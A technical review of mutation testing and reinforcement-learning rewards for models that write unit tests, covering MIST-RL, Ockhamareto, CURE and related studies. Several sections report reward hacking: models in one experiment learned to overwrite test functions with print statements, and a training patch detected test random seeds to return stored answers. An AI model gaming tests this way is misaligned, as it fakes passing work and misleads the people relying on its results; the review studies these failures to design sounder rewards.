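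The mutation score in such a contest is hard to interpret because it rises after the test writer's turn and falls after the mutant writer's. A low score may only mean that the latest mutants are hard to detect. Tracking progress requires a separate, fixed set of mutants.

### Coverage as feedback

Many test generators send the model a list of lines that no test has run. Because coverage comes mostly from the prefix, this feedback can't help the model strengthen `assertNotNull(cm)`, and even a test with no assertion can cover the listed lines. In one of MutGen's benchmark problems, model-written tests covered every line and branch but had a mutation score of 4%.

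*MuMuTestUp* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test repair in Wikidata Toolkit, a Java library. The test expected a method to return a certain web address, but a later code change altered that address, so the expected value needed updating. ReAccept, an older repair tool that uses coverage feedback, removed the expected address and kept the method call, so coverage stayed the same but the test no longer checked the returned address. MuMuTestUp, which also feeds back surviving mutants, kept the comparison and corrected the address. On 571 outdated tests, it beat the best earlier tool by 16.66% in mutation score but only 5.33% in line coverage.

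AdverTest provides a more direct comparison. On 50 of the Java bugs, Chang and colleagues changed what the test writer received and left most of the system alone:

| Feedback to the test writer | Bugs detected | Line coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors written by a model | 54% | 88% |
| Survivors made by fixed rules | 46% | 86% |
| A notice that mutants survived, with no details | 40% | 78% |
| Uncovered lines, with no mutants | 34% | 80% |
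| None, after a single round | 26% | 69% |

Replacing surviving mutants with uncovered lines in the feedback lost ten bugs out of 50, a substantial drop. The gap between model-written and rule-based mutants was only four bugs, which could easily be chance, so a builder who already has a conventional mutation tool can reasonably start with that.

Coverage is still worth collecting, because no assertion can detect a fault on a line that the test never runs. Collecting it also takes little compute, so it makes sense to fill the large gaps in coverage first.

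### Hardware assertions that hold vacuously

Chip designers also see assertions pass for the wrong reason. They write a design as code and use a formal verification tool to check that an assertion holds for every possible input, often up to a fixed number of clock cycles. An assertion might state that whenever a request arrives, a grant follows within two cycles. If the setup accidentally rules out all requests, nothing can violate this assertion, so it holds vacuously. Even a strict assertion can pass this way, because the fault is in the setup, as it was in the email test where every message had already been seen.

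In *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026) plant 20 faults in a design and check whether the model's assertions still hold. If the assertions detect fewer than 85% of the valid faults, they send the undetected ones back to the model for another round.

Six of seven designs ended with 90% to 100% of the faults detected. But four of those six reached that range in the first round, before any feedback, so the study is better evidence for the check than for the feedback. With 20 faults, each one also moves the score by five percentage points.

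The seventh design, a memory controller, reached only 36.8% in its best round, the fourth. Some of the planted faults changed its internal timing without any visible effect in the cycles the tool explored. Stronger assertions could not have detected them, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues warn against treating a low score as proof of weak assertions.

*AssertCoder* (Tian, Ci and colleagues, 2025) also returns undetected faults to the model, but it writes hardware assertions from the specification and never shows the model the design's code, so the model is less likely to copy a bug from the design. It deletes any assertion that detects no planted fault, which is a little crude, since a useful assertion may check something that none of the faults affected.

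### Which survivors to show

A mutant can survive for three different reasons, and only one of them is a weak assertion. Chang and colleagues suggest telling the model which reason applies, though AdverTest doesn't do so yet. In the connection test, the three cases might look like this:

| Why the mutant survived | Example | What the model should change |
|---|---|---|
| The test never ran the faulty line | The fault is in `remove`, which the prefix doesn't call | Add a call to `remove` |
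| The line ran but had no effect | `add` loses every second connection, and the test adds only one | Add a second connection |
| The effect was there but the test didn't check it | `add` stores the connection twice, and the test ends with a null check | Strengthen the assertion |

For a tool like ChatAssert, which can't change the prefix, only the last kind of survivor is useful. Sending the others would push the model to fix an assertion that isn't at fault. Coverage data identifies the first kind. The tool can tell the other two apart by comparing the original program's state at the end of the prefix with the mutant's.

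MuTAP sends the model one surviving mutant at a time, partly because its models accepted only short prompts, while MutGen sends many. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches with everything else equal. Either approach benefits from running each new test on all the survivors. In Straubinger and colleagues' experiment, the loops found a test for nearly 60% of the mutants they targeted, but the finished test suites killed about 80%, because many tests also killed mutants they were not written for.

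The location of the mutants matters too. When Chang and colleagues adapted AdverTest to Python, it detected 7 of 12 recent bugs. Many tested lines had no mutants, and after the team added mutants to those lines, it detected 11. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) tries to find such gaps by showing the model the existing tests before it writes a mutant. The study counts a mutant as a serious gap only if it passes those tests but fails a much larger suite. Most projects have no larger suite, so they would need the model to write a test that kills the mutant instead.

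Runtime restricts how many surviving mutants a tool can pursue. AdverTest saves model calls by waiting until the next round to check whether a new test killed its mutant. ACH uses only one mutant per class.

### Mutants that no test can kill

A loop could spend its whole budget on a single equivalent mutant. The problem can be worse when a model writes the mutants. Foster and colleagues examined 381 of ACH's mutants by hand and found that 36% were equivalent. In many of these, the model had added a comment about a bug without changing the code. The model that checked for equivalence caught fewer than half of the equivalent mutants, but it caught 96% once ACH stripped the added comments and discarded exact copies.

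ACH can tolerate the remaining equivalent mutants. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that engineers see only tests that have killed a mutant, so an equivalent mutant wastes only computing time.

Letting the model declare a mutant equivalent and move on is riskier. In Straubinger and colleagues' experiment, at least one method made that claim about each of 2,427 mutants, but by their estimate only about 146 were equivalent. Most of the others that they checked by hand needed only a simple test. Declaring a hard mutant equivalent lets the model finish without writing a strong test, much as the null check did in the old loop. A builder should cap the number of attempts and record any mutant that survives them as unresolved, whatever the model claims.

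### Tests tailored to one mutant

Once the loop rewards killing mutants, the mutation score becomes a proxy too, and a test can kill a mutant without checking anything users care about. Straubinger and colleagues describe a program that splits text at line breaks and keeps only the first piece. A mutant raises the maximum number of splits from 1 to 2, which doesn't change the first piece. A test could still kill it by passing in a fake string object that fails unless the program requests exactly one split. That test would also reject harmless rewrites of the line.

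In about a third of cases in the experiment, the model kept writing tests that needed the program and the mutant side by side, which is impossible in a normal test suite. A few tests modified the code they were supposed to check, so the tool should run every test on a fresh copy of each version.

To detect tailoring, a builder can withhold some of the mutants from the model. If the tests kill nearly all the mutants the model was shown but far fewer of the comparable ones it wasn't, they probably fit the examples too closely. Withheld mutants won't reveal brittleness, so the builder should also run the tests after making some harmless edits to the program.

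### When the program itself is wrong

Feeding surviving mutants back to the model doesn't help the loop detect a bug already in the program, and can make matters worse. With the faulty `isLeapYear`, for instance, the loop may send back a mutant that happens to correct the bug, and prompt the model for a test that passes on the buggy code and fails on the corrected version.

Repair steps add to the danger. When an assertion fails, MuTAP replaces the expected value with the value the program returned, and MutGen prompts the model to make the same repair. If a correct assertion exposed a bug, this repair would make it expect the buggy output before the tool ran any mutants.

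AdverTest's results don't show that it avoids this problem, because Chang and colleagues generated every test from the corrected program and used the buggy version only for scoring. The 66.6% therefore measures how well the tests would catch a bug introduced later. In the Python experiment, one helpful mutant altered a line that existed only because a developer had already fixed the bug. Charoosaei and colleagues cite a study in which writing tests from faulty code instead of correct code cut fault detection from 25% to about 14%.

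Step 6 runs each new test on both versions, so the loop can flag tests that fail on the program but pass on the mutant without any extra runs. Usually the model has made a mistake in such a test, but the test may have exposed a bug in the program. The tool should compare the test with the requirement, or show it to a person, before it repairs anything.

When code has just changed, the previous version can serve as the trusted program. Becker and colleagues treat the proposed change as a mutant and ask the model for a test that passes on the old version and fails on the new one. In a second method, the model infers what the change is for and what could go wrong. It then plants those faults in the old version and writes tests that catch them, and the tool runs the tests on the real change. The first method produced a failing test for 4.0% of changes and the second for 7.9%.

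A failing test may only mean that an engineer changed the behaviour on purpose, so Meta filtered the failures with rules and language models before contacting engineers. They received 41 reports and confirmed that 8 were real bugs, 4 of which would have caused serious failures. They needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm.

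## Training rewards for models that write tests

A repair loop that accepts a null check weakens one test, but rewarding that check during training makes the model slightly more likely to use null checks in every program it writes tests for afterwards.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt. It then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

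Suppose a model writes eight assertions for the connection test and earns 1 point for each that passes. Seven are exact checks, of which three pass, and the eighth is `assertNotNull(cm)`, which also passes. The average score is 0.5 for the whole group, 1 for the null check, and 0.43 for the exact checks. Training on these scores makes null checks more likely and exact checks a little less likely, even though three of the exact checks were right.

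### Test tampering learned in training

*From Rebound to Remedy* describes an experiment in which a model quickly learned to replace assertions with print statements. The researchers trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested it.

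Both models went through the same three phases in all five repeats. For about the first 10 training steps, they often rewrote the tests, but with real assertions that their own programs then failed. Next they went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements, which can't fail. After 200 steps, Phi-4-mini cheated on 99.9% of new problems when it had write access and solved only 1.2% of them when it didn't. A copy trained without write access solved 15.2%.

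The models returned to cheating because solving problems without it brought them little reward. When the researchers limited how many correct programs could count towards each update, cheating took over sooner. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to cheating, although Llama did. If the same holds for models that write assertions, null checks will spread fastest on tests where exact checks rarely pass. Including declarations such as `poolKey` in the training prompts should then help, because more exact checks would receive the reward.

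The researchers also tried to suppress the habit during training. They found a direction in the model's internal activations that separates sentences about taking shortcuts from sentences about doing a job properly. Each attempt got a score z for how far it leaned towards shortcuts compared with the rest of its group. If z was above zero, they changed the attempt's reward r to

r × (1 − α × σ(z)),

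where σ(z) lies between 0.5 and 1. Phi-4-mini still cheated 84.0% of the time with α = 1, but only 24.9% of the time with α = 2. The formula suggests why. With α = 1, a successful cheat keeps a positive reward, and with α = 2 its reward becomes negative.

A penalty for attempts that Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged as cheating did nearly as well, at 31.6%. The penalty has to be large enough to offset the cheats that the judge misses. With the rewards above, a successful cheat earns 3.5 points and an honest program that compiles but fails earns 0.5. If the judge catches a share c of the cheats, cheating earns less on average than honest failure only if the penalty exceeds 3/c. If the judge catches 80%, the penalty must exceed 3.75 points, which is more than the reward for passing every test. A large penalty also does more harm when the judge flags an honest program.

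Taking away write access worked better than any of these methods. Phi-4-mini trained without it cheated only 2.5% of the time when the researchers later gave it the chance, and they acknowledge that restricting permissions is generally simpler. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar training setup. The developers graded each patch in a separate environment, so that changes to the model's own environment couldn't affect the grader, and removed commit history that might reveal the solution. A judge model then examined the patches that passed, and those it classed as successful hacks received no reward.

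A model whose job is to write tests has to be free to choose the assertions, so isolation can't solve the whole problem. The reward must also make a weak assertion like `assertNotNull(cm)` a bad choice.

### Building the reward

The table scores five checks for the connection test in four ways. It uses the same five mutants of the connection manager as before, and a reference solution, a version of the manager that somebody has accepted as correct. The last column also uses a few correct variants, rewrites of the reference solution that behave the same way.

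| Check | Pass only | Kills only | Pass × kills | Pass × (kills − rejected variants) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `assertNotNull(cm)` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `assertTrue(n > 0)` | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| `assertEquals(1, n)` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `fail()` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Compare the source code with a stored copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the reward is for passing alone, the null check scores as much as the exact check and is much easier to get right. If the reward is for kills alone, `fail()` scores as much as the exact check, because a test that always fails also fails on every mutant. Multiplying the two gives

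R = g × k,

where g is 1 if the test passes on the reference solution and 0 otherwise, and k is the share of mutants killed. The null check and `fail()` now both earn nothing. In the group of eight attempts, assuming each passing exact check kills every mutant, the average drops to 0.375. The null check scores below it and the exact checks still average 0.43, so training now pushes in the right direction.

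As before, k should leave out mutants that the test prefix kills by itself. Also, g must come from the reference solution, not from the code the model is testing, or the reward will favour assertions that match that code's buggy behaviour.

*GRPO with State Mutations* (2026) uses a gate of this kind to train a model that plans tests for hardware designs. A plan earns credit for detecting faults only if the correct design passes, a rule the researchers added to prevent reward hacking. But a gate leaves many attempts with no reward. If all eight attempts at a task score zero, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from them. The researchers list sparse rewards among their biggest difficulties in training.

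A model that writes whole suites needs another rule, because it could write `assertEquals(1, n)` ten times and collect ten rewards. The reward should credit each test only with mutants that no earlier test killed. If `assertTrue(n > 0)` comes first, it earns 0.6, a following `assertEquals(1, n)` earns 0.4, and further copies earn nothing. The credits always add up to the suite's mutation score.

The last column subtracts the share of correct variants that a check rejects. The check that compares code with the stored source rejects all of them, so its score drops from 1 to 0. A developer could make the variants with harmless edits like the ones Haroon and colleagues used.

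The reward for a failing test also affects how cautious the model becomes. In the table, a wrong guess and a null check both earn 0, so a model that is unsure of the expected value loses nothing by attempting an exact check. If a wrong guess earns less than a null check, the null check can become the better choice.

### MIST-RL

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, trained a model to write Python tests one at a time. The reward for test number t in a suite depends on what happens when it runs:

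- If it fails on the reference solution, it earns a penalty, R_fail.
- If it passes but kills no new mutants, it earns −ρ, where ρ = 0.5 × e^(t/10).
- If it passes and kills new mutants, it earns α × Q + β × Δ.

Δ grows with the number of new kills. Q roughly scores the form of the assertion, favouring strict equality checks over general true/false checks. Its weight, α, is only 0.05. The penalty ρ grows with each test, so padding a long suite lowers the reward more than padding a short one.

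On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, MIST-RL killed 74.0% of mutants with an average of 6.1 tests. CodeRM-8B, the test-writing model that Zhu and colleagues started from, killed 45.5% with 7.6 tests. When MIST-RL also got credit for killing mutants that earlier tests had already killed, its kill rate fell to 65.1%. Without the penalty ρ, the average suite grew to 14.2 tests.

In one problem, a program must decide whether rotating a list can sort it. One mutant never checks the rotation by one place. CodeRM-8B's test missed this bug because its list needs two rotations, which the mutant handles correctly. MIST-RL's test caught it with `[2, 1]`, which needs exactly one.

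Zhu and colleagues also used the tests to pick the best of ten candidate programs for each problem. The program they picked was correct for 48.8% of problems with MIST-RL's tests and 45.7% with CodeRM-8B's. That is a difference of five problems out of 164, so it's weak evidence of a practical benefit.

The paper gives two values for R_fail, −1 and −10, and two for β, 3 and 1. The choice affects how sure a model must be before an exact check is worth attempting. Suppose the model is writing its first test for the connection manager and isn't sure of the count. A null check earns about −0.55. With β = 3 and R_fail = −1, an exact check that would kill all five mutants is worth attempting if it has more than a 3% chance of being right. With β = 1 and R_fail = −10, the chance has to exceed 62%, so a model that is 50% sure should write the null check.

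### Ockhamareto

MIST-RL runs each test before the model writes the next. Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, have the model write the whole suite in a single response, which is faster but makes it harder to tell which tests deserve the credit. Their basic reward is a sum instead of a product:

q = 0.2 × (share of tests that pass on the reference solution) + 0.8 × (mutation score).

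They give no reward for coverage, because an assertion such as `f(x) is not None` would get that reward without checking whether the result is correct. Their formula would still give 0.2 to a suite made up entirely of null checks.

One way to divide credit among the tests is to count how many mutants each test was the first to kill. Suppose three passing tests are the first to kill 40, 2 and 0 mutants out of 100. Their scores are 0.40, 0.02 and 0, which average 0.14. Subtracting the average from each score and halving the result gives +0.13, −0.06 and −0.07. Training adds these amounts to the learning signal for the text of each test, so the model learns to write more tests like the first and fewer like the other two.

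Huang and colleagues also give a bonus to concise suites. The model writes eight suites for each function, and one suite dominates another if it is at least as good on both q and size and better on at least one. Only undominated suites get the bonus, which is 0.15 plus up to another 0.15 for being short.

Under the paper's definition, a larger suite can't dominate a smaller one, so the paper is wrong that a suite which gives up quality to be shorter is always dominated by a larger, better one. If only one of the eight suites has a single test, that suite gets the full bonus, for a total reward of 0.5, even if the test is a null check. The largest undominated suite, if all its tests pass, has to kill about 19% of the mutants to earn more. On functions that are hard for the model to test, a lone null check could therefore earn the highest reward.

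In practice this doesn't seem to have ruined the training. The table compares Ockhamareto with MIST-RL, which Huang and colleagues retrained on the same 4-billion-parameter model. They counted only the first five tests in each suite.

| Benchmark | Method | Faults detected | Tests that pass on correct code | Tests counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnLeakedTestBench | MIST-RL | 31.3% | 72.7% | 4.67 |
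| UnLeakedTestBench | Ockhamareto | 49.9% | 68.8% | 2.60 |
| CodeContests | MIST-RL | 32.4% | 64.1% | 4.90 |
| CodeContests | Ockhamareto | 44.6% | 61.5% | 3.04 |
| TestGenEval-Lite | MIST-RL | 18.4% | 85.0% | 5.00 |
| TestGenEval-Lite | Ockhamareto | 23.1% | 57.6% | 3.33 |

The CodeContests result is the most convincing, because its faults are incorrect programs that people submitted, not mutants like those in the reward. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to MIST-RL, whose model was trained to write one test at a time but had to write whole suites here.

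Ockhamareto's tests raise many false alarms. On TestGenEval-Lite, which uses large projects such as Django, 42% of them failed on correct code, compared with 15% of MIST-RL's. When the model grew from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters, Ockhamareto's mutation score on UnLeakedTestBench rose from 49.9% to 61.0%, but the share of tests that passed on correct code fell from 68.8% to 60.1%. One likely cause is that the reward gives killing mutants four times as much weight as correctness. Anyone who copies this design for code without a reference solution would probably do better to give correctness more weight or use a gate.

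### Training test writers against code writers

MIST-RL and Ockhamareto both show the model correct code during training, so the model can do well by working out what the code returns and asserting that value. When the code has a bug, the same approach can make it assert the wrong value, and neither reward discourages this. Some researchers instead train the test writer on faulty programs generated by a second model or by the same model in another role.

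*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CURE, a method that trains one model to write both programs and tests. The model writes a batch of programs and a batch of tests from each task description, and CURE runs every test on every program. CURE counts a program as correct if it passes existing tests that the researchers trust.

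CURE's reward comes from a calculation of how well a set of tests picks out correct programs. Let p be the chance that a test is right, a the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and b the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test. The quantity to maximise is

μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b.

If μ is positive, adding tests makes it increasingly certain that a correct program passes more of them than a wrong one. The larger μ is, the fewer tests are needed.

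For a null check, p and a are both 1, so μ is 0. For a test that always fails, p and b are both 0, so μ is again 0. The product g × k also gives 0 in both cases. But μ is negative for a test that rejects correct programs and accepts wrong ones, as a test that asserts buggy behavior does. The product gives such a test 0, the same score as a null check.

In training, CURE estimates this quantity for each test separately. A test that accepts every correct program gains a point for each wrong program it rejects. A test that rejects even one correct program loses a point for each wrong program it accepts. Suppose 10 of the 16 programs in a batch are wrong. A test that accepts all six correct programs and rejects seven of the wrong ones scores 7, while a test that rejects a correct program and accepts six of the wrong ones scores −6. The correct programs in a batch can differ from one another,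 so they also serve as correct variants, and an over-exact test is likely to reject one of them.

Wang and colleagues warn that rewarding a test only for accepting every correct program would encourage trivial tests. Their 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved at writing programs by 5.3% on average, and by 9.0% when the model's own tests were used to pick the best of 16 attempts.

In *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025) use a method called UTRL to train two models against each other. The test writer earns its reward by exposing faults in the code writer's programs, and the code writer learns to pass the tests. As the code writer improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to find, which gives the test writer harder examples to train on. Lee and colleagues report that a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote better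 tests than GPT-4.1, a much larger but now old model.

*ATGen* (2025) describes a more direct way to produce hard examples. A code generator looks for a wrong program that passes the test writer's current test but fails a trusted set of tests. The test writer then gets the task description and that program. It earns a reward for predicting the right output and for making the program fail. Copying the expected value from the program would earn no credit for exposing the fault, so this setup discourages copying.

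In *ACE* (2026), the test writer supplies only inputs, not expected outputs. Because the model writes no assertions, it can't earn reward with weak ones, but this training also can't teach it to write strong ones.

All these methods still need a trusted way to decide which programs are correct. CURE needs trusted tests but not reference solutions, and *LLM-Based Test Generation* points out that UTRL uses reference programs in training. Without trusted tests or programs, the two models could make the same mistake. If both treated 1900 as a leap year, the tests would accept the faulty `isLeapYear` and both models would score well.

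The test writer may also learn the habits of one code writer instead of how to find faults in general. To check for this, the review recommends freezing the trained test writer and testing it on new tasks, using faulty programs from independent sources and other model families.

### Predicting test quality without running tests

Mutation scores are slow to compute, and training needs thousands of them. Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM-RF*, trained a model to predict the results instead. It reads the source code, the existing tests and one new test, and predicts whether the new test will run successfully, raise coverage and raise the mutation score. A 22-billion-parameter version took under three hours, compared with several days for building and running the projects.

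The predictions aren't very accurate. The best version had an average F1 score of 0.69 across the three questions and 0.63 for the mutation score. Bruches and colleagues also had it rate tests by the six models that appeared in TAM-Eval. A test counted as useful if it ran correctly and raised either coverage or the mutation score:

| Model that wrote the tests | Useful according to RM-RF | Useful when run |
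|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29% | 30% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 27% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27% | 8% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 17% | 9% |
| Devstral-Small | 16% | 10% |

RM-RF's predictions for GPT-5 look close only because large errors cancel out. It classified 41% of GPT-5's Go tests as useful when 67% were, and 27% of GPT-5's Java tests when only 7% were. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, at least 70% of the tests RM-RF classified as useful were not, even assuming it identified every useful test.

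Bruches and colleagues suggest using RM-RF as a training reward but haven't tried it. This would give the test writer a new reward to game. A test that kills no mutants can't get a mutation reward from a real run, but it can get one from a predictor that scores it too highly. For example, `assertEquals(0, cm.count("default"))` looks strict, and a predictor that has learned to associate strict assertions with good tests might overrate it. Training would then make such tests more common, and the predictor would become less accurate as the test writer found more of its mistakes.

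A predictor is safer as a filter that could choose which candidate tests to run, with only the results of those runs counting towards the reward. Running a random sample of the tests it rejects would show whether it is discarding good ones. A growing gap between its predictions and the results would be a sign of gaming.

### When the tests behind the reward are wrong

Developers also use tests as the reward when they train models to write programs. The task, the code and the tests form a training environment. If a wrong program passes the tests, training rewards it.

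In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) checked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Each task has a gold patch, the fix the project accepted. Rajan called a task hackable if its tests also accepted a patch that behaved differently from the gold patch. Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%. Not all of these patches are wrong, since two good fixes can differ in details. With Sonnet 5.5, the difference affected a case described in the issue for 21.8% of the tasks. The models could see part of the gold patch, and without it Sonnet 5.5's hackable rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0%.

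Wrong patches also reach real training data. Rajan ran 873 test-passing patches that other researchers had used to train a coding agent. Of these, 19.4% gave a different result from the accepted fix on a case described in the issue, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. One patch detected the random seeds that the tests used and returned answers from a stored table. Errors like these would affect a method such as CURE, which treats a program as correct if it passes the trusted tests. If such a program is wrong, a strong test that rejects it loses points.

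#### Model-written repairs

Rajan had Sonnet 4 write stricter tests for the tasks with the weakest checks, aiming to reject the wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that clearly passed or failed on the gold patch, 65 (61.9%) failed, so a reward based on such tests would penalize correct programs. Rajan examined six of the failures in detail and found that all came from ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the documentation.

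A model judge then had to decide whether each test blocked the wrong patch it was written for. Over four runs it answered yes 92 times, and Rajan was able to check 61 of those answers by running the test on both patches:

| What happened when the test ran | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| It passed on the gold patch and failed on the wrong one, as the judge said | 31 |
| It failed on the gold patch | 14 |
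| It passed on both patches | 16 |

The judge was right about half the time. The 16 tests that passed on both patches are like the null check in the connection test. All 14 tests in the second row came from a single run, in which Rajan didn't try the tests on the gold patch before giving them to the judge. In that run, the judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were fixed, but running the tests confirmed one. The other three runs discarded tests that failed on the gold patch, and in those runs the judge was right on 26 of the 42 answers Rajan could check.

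Eight tasks is a small sample, and a newer judge might do better, but there is little reason to rely on a judge when the answer can be found by running tests twice. Checking by execution also doesn't prevent good repairs. In a later, larger effort with newer models, Rajan obtained tests that passed on the accepted fix and failed on the wrong patch for 290 of 324 wrong patches.

Models write trivial checks in other kinds of reward too. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), early versions of the reward programs for agents that use a computer sometimes gave points just because a spreadsheet file existed, so an empty file would have earned them. The developers now scan each reward program for such patterns, reject any program that contains one and tell the model which pattern to remove.

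#### What to run and what to judge

A training pipeline should answer these questions by running the test:

- Does it pass on the reference solution?
- Does it fail on the mutant or wrong program that it is supposed to catch?
- Does it pass on other correct versions of the program?

Rajan recommends treating a run that crashes or never starts as a failure, after two silent errors in the audit's code. In one, a script applied only the parts of a patch that fit and ran the tests anyway. In the other, a later run had overwritten the file of incorrect patches, so the model wrote tests against the wrong targets.

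A judge is still useful for questions that execution can't settle, such as whether a difference in behaviour breaks a requirement. Rajan's reviewers had this narrower job when they examined the training data. They could dismiss a difference that a run had found, but they couldn't add one.
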